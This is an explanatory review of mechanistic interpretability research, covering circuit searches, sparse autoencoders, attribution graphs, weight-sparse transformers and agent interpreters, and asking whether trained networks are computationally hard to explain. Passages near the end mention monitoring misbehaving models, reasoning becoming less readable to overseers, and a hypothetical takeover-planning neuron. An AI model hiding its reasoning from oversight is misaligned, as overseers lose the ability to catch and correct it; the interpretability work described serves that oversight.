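Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards, looking first for heads that directly affected the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" and then for heads that influenced those. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads out of 144, but testing heads one at a time at each stage takes far fewer tests. As with induction heads, this search works only because single heads stand out, so the circuit is some evidence of exploitable structure.

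The explanation has gaps, some of which involve combinations of heads. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little took over their function. A search that removed heads one at a time from the intact model could easily miss these backups.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the circuit was complete, meaning that removing any group of its heads should affect the circuit and the whole model in about the same way. The 26 heads form about 67 million groups, so they tested only a selection. A greedy search for bad cases found groups for which the circuit and the model behaved quite differently. With 100 prompts per group, a modern graphics processor could probably test every group in days or weeks, so this result doesn't show that GPT-2 small is hard to explain.

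### Comparing automated searches

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares automated methods for finding circuits. Each method produces circuits of several sizes, and it scores well if even the small ones preserve most of the model's behaviour.

Attribution methods and mask optimisation did best. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate how much the behaviour depends on each component, which takes only a few runs of the model, however many components it has. Mask optimisation scales each component's contribution by a number between 0 and 1, then uses gradient descent to lower as many of these numbers as possible without losing the behaviour. Both are heuristics that are not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

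A competition based on the benchmark soon produced improvements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that it helped to combine several methods and filter out components whose contribution was unstable. These ideas are fairly simple, so earlier circuits were probably worse than they had to be. This supports the view that the poor results Adolfi and colleagues cite arose because people hadn't tried hard enough.

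The ranking doesn't show how close the top methods come to the best possible circuit, because nobody knows the smallest faithful circuit in an ordinary language model. A method could rank first with circuits ten times larger than necessary. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing methods on networks trained to contain a known circuit, such as the small transformers in InterpBench. But these circuits may be easier to find than those that ordinary training produces.

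### Sparse autoencoders

Attention heads are large, and one head can do many unrelated jobs. Researchers wanted smaller parts to study, but a language model's neurons (the hidden units of its perceptrons) seemed impossible to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

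The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A thousand neurons have 499,500 such pairs, too many for people to go through by hand.

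A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to recover the concepts. It approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list much longer than the number of neurons. Training penalises both the approximation error and the amount of feature activity. This is a heuristic for sparse coding when the dictionary, here the list of features, is unknown. Sparse coding is NP-hard in general, but a single training run always produces a full list of features.

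Early results were encouraging. One feature in a model with 512 neurons appeared to represent God. But Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2024 and 2025, different teams got different features from the same model, and features turned out to be vaguer than their labels. The God feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

The usual summary scores also don't reliably distinguish features that reflect learned computation from those that appear in networks with random weights. A good score is therefore weak evidence that training produced structure that a search for explanations could use.

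The features were also disappointing in practical use. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples, detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. Mueller and colleagues found that the features were no better than plain neurons for locating the variables a model computes with.

The main problem here is probably that the features describe the network in the wrong terms, rather than that finding them is NP-hard. Different teams could have got different features because their searches got stuck in different places, or because several lists of features are about equally good, like the five irreducible circuits in the six-node XOR network. Even a perfect solution to the sparse coding problem would only describe a layer's activity with as few directions as possible, and the model might not compute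 with those directions.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used features to explain a model's individual answers. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and predict the output of a model's perceptrons. Substituting a transcoder for the perceptrons gives a replacement model with more readable parts. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for a small model with 18 layers, and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

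The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence. To explain the model's answer to a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added the replacement's errors back in as unexplained terms, so that its output matched the original's. They also fixed every head's attention weights at their values for that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and calculating them all gives a graph that leads from the prompt to the answer.

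For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for outputting D, A and G in the right positions, which activate a feature for outputting "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which their method doesn't explain.

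They also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the graph computes the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9 = 15. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and combining all the paths gives 95. To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the features for the final 6. The model then answered 98, as if it had computed the last digit by adding 9 to itself. But when they reversed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

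The full graphs are too large to read. Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by only 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain. Researchers then group similar features by hand, because none of the automated methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried worked well enough.

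In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the method.

The failures on the other prompts could come from computational hardness, but they could also come from two gaps in the method. It takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain an answer that depends mainly on where the heads attend, and it leaves the error terms unexplained. Researchers could fill both gaps without solving any NP-hard problem.

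The successes don't refute the theorems either. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the answer, and a computer can calculate influence quickly in any network. The resulting graph accounts for most of the model's behaviour on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues don't claim that it is the smallest possible graph, which would be hard to find.

Explaining a model's behavior on all prompts is harder than explaining it on one. Two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, so many of the connections in the weights don't matter in practice. Ameisen and colleagues filtered these out by measuring how often features were active together, which required information about typical inputs as well as the weights. The filter also distorted some of the remaining connections.

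### Training for sparse weights

A developer can train a network to have small circuits instead of searching for them in an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of the weights to zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the trained networks down to the parts needed for simple tasks.

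In one task, the network has to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the circuit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

On average, the circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense networks with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit from a sparse network severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

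Sparsity makes a network of a given size less capable. Larger networks ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The largest open language models have more than a trillion weights.

The sparse and dense networks had a similar loss, so that level of performance doesn't require large circuits. Ordinary training produced large circuits anyway, presumably because the usual loss doesn't reward small ones. This is evidence that gradient descent on its own doesn't produce the structure that circuit searches need. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the same conclusion, since it found explanations for a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in sparse transformers, but not in dense models.

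However, the factor of 16 compares the circuits that pruning found, and nobody knows the size of the smallest ones. The dense networks may need more components, which would make their explanations longer, or they may contain small circuits that pruning missed. In the second case, short explanations exist but the search fails to find them, as people who expect hardness in trained networks would predict. Planting a small circuit in a dense network and pruning that network in the same way would help separate these possibilities.

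Sparse weights don't guarantee an easy search either. In a clique network built from a graph with 1,000 vertices and many edges, only about 0.3% of the weights are nonzero, because each edge unit takes input from only two vertex units. Finding the smallest circuits in such networks is still NP-hard.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

Ordinary networks may have more readable parts than these comparisons suggest. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the field's best-known examples of superposition. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

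He makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he counted positive and negative activity as separate "poles" of each neuron. He estimated that about 90% of the poles have one main function and 7% have two related functions, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. With newer AI tools, he finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model's weights haven't changed, so much of the earlier difficulty seems to have come from the tools, and the 2023 result probably wasn't evidence of hardness.

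Some of the increase may come from a looser standard, though. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also warns against comparing the old 1.7% directly with the new 90%.

Other work gives Cammarata some support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits directly through neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about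 John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel, although the two prompts have little in common. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Readable neurons would make it much easier to label the parts of a network, and the work would grow only in proportion to the number of neurons. Finding the right combination of parts could still be hard. Every unit in a clique network has a clear job, but labelling them all correctly would still not provide an efficient way to find the smallest circuit.

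Nanda has a related worry about real models. In the Hindustan Times article, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons to label, but about 47 billion pairs and 5 × 10¹⁵ groups of three.

Most of those groups probably never matter, because only some neurons are important for any one token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on a Qwen model that uses only part of its network for each token. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the parts the model selected, along with one part that is always on, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

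inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same limit on the loss to compare 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A search that checks those neurons one at a time would take 20 times as long on the largest model, and one that checks every pair would take 400 times as long. If a search had to try every subset, the number of neurons in the exponent would be 20 times larger. The counts don't show which kind of search an explanation would require.

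Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports. His figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how those neurons produce the model's answers.

### AI agents as interpreters

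If explaining a model mostly requires labour, AI agents can do much of it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes competing explanations of a feature, writes prompts to distinguish between them, and revises its explanation based on the results. The system worked better than asking a model once for a label, both on Google's Gemma-2 models and on neurons in weight-sparse transformers. Tigges and colleagues also use agents to write descriptions of neurons, then test how well the descriptions predict when the neurons will fire.

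Explaining how parts work together is harder. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that automated methods mostly locate circuits and leave the explaining to people. It used InterpBench to test whether agents could explain the circuits instead, and found them useful but uneven. The agents had trouble designing good checks of their own explanations and running the code for those checks. Better agents may well overcome both problems, and neither is evidence that the circuits are computationally hard to explain.

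Published circuits make poor tests of these agents, because an agent that seems to rediscover one may have memorized it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows OpenAI's GPT-5 describing the indirect-object circuit by referring to previously reported heads. The model also credited the original work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

Adding more agents also can't overcome exponential growth. A million agents could label all the neurons in GPT-2 XL a million times faster than one could. But in a brute-force search through every possible circuit, a million times more work is only enough to handle a model with about 20 more components, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Agents will make progress on large models only if useful explanations don't require such a search, or if the agents find a better way to do it.

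### Why two large teams changed their aims

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team uses experiments to measure its progress.

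*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and using complex ones only when those fail. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites a case where steering (adding a chosen direction to a model's activity) worked better than more complex methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would focus more on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He writes that researchers need to investigate misbehaviour by current models, and that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch it. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is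 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

None of these reasons depends on how much computation it takes to find an explanation. A team can give up a feasible project because another is more urgent or because a linear probe is good enough. So these decisions aren't evidence that trained networks are computationally hard to explain.

In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said that the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and he blamed "complexities and messiness". He probably meant that a full explanation would be very long, with a great many special cases. That is a claim about description length, and it could be true even if every special case were easy to find.

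A network with no short explanation can look the same as one whose short explanation nobody has found. The cat-and-car neuron seemed messy until someone thought of a V shape, and a modular addition network with its numbers shuffled would also seem messy.

Nanda also sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. The theorems are most relevant to this goal, because a guarantee has to hold for every input it covers, including rare combinations like pointed objects and socks. In the worst case, even checking such a guarantee is hard. The theorems don't establish whether checking is also hard for the networks people train, and none of the experiments on language models described here measured how the computation it requires grows with model size.
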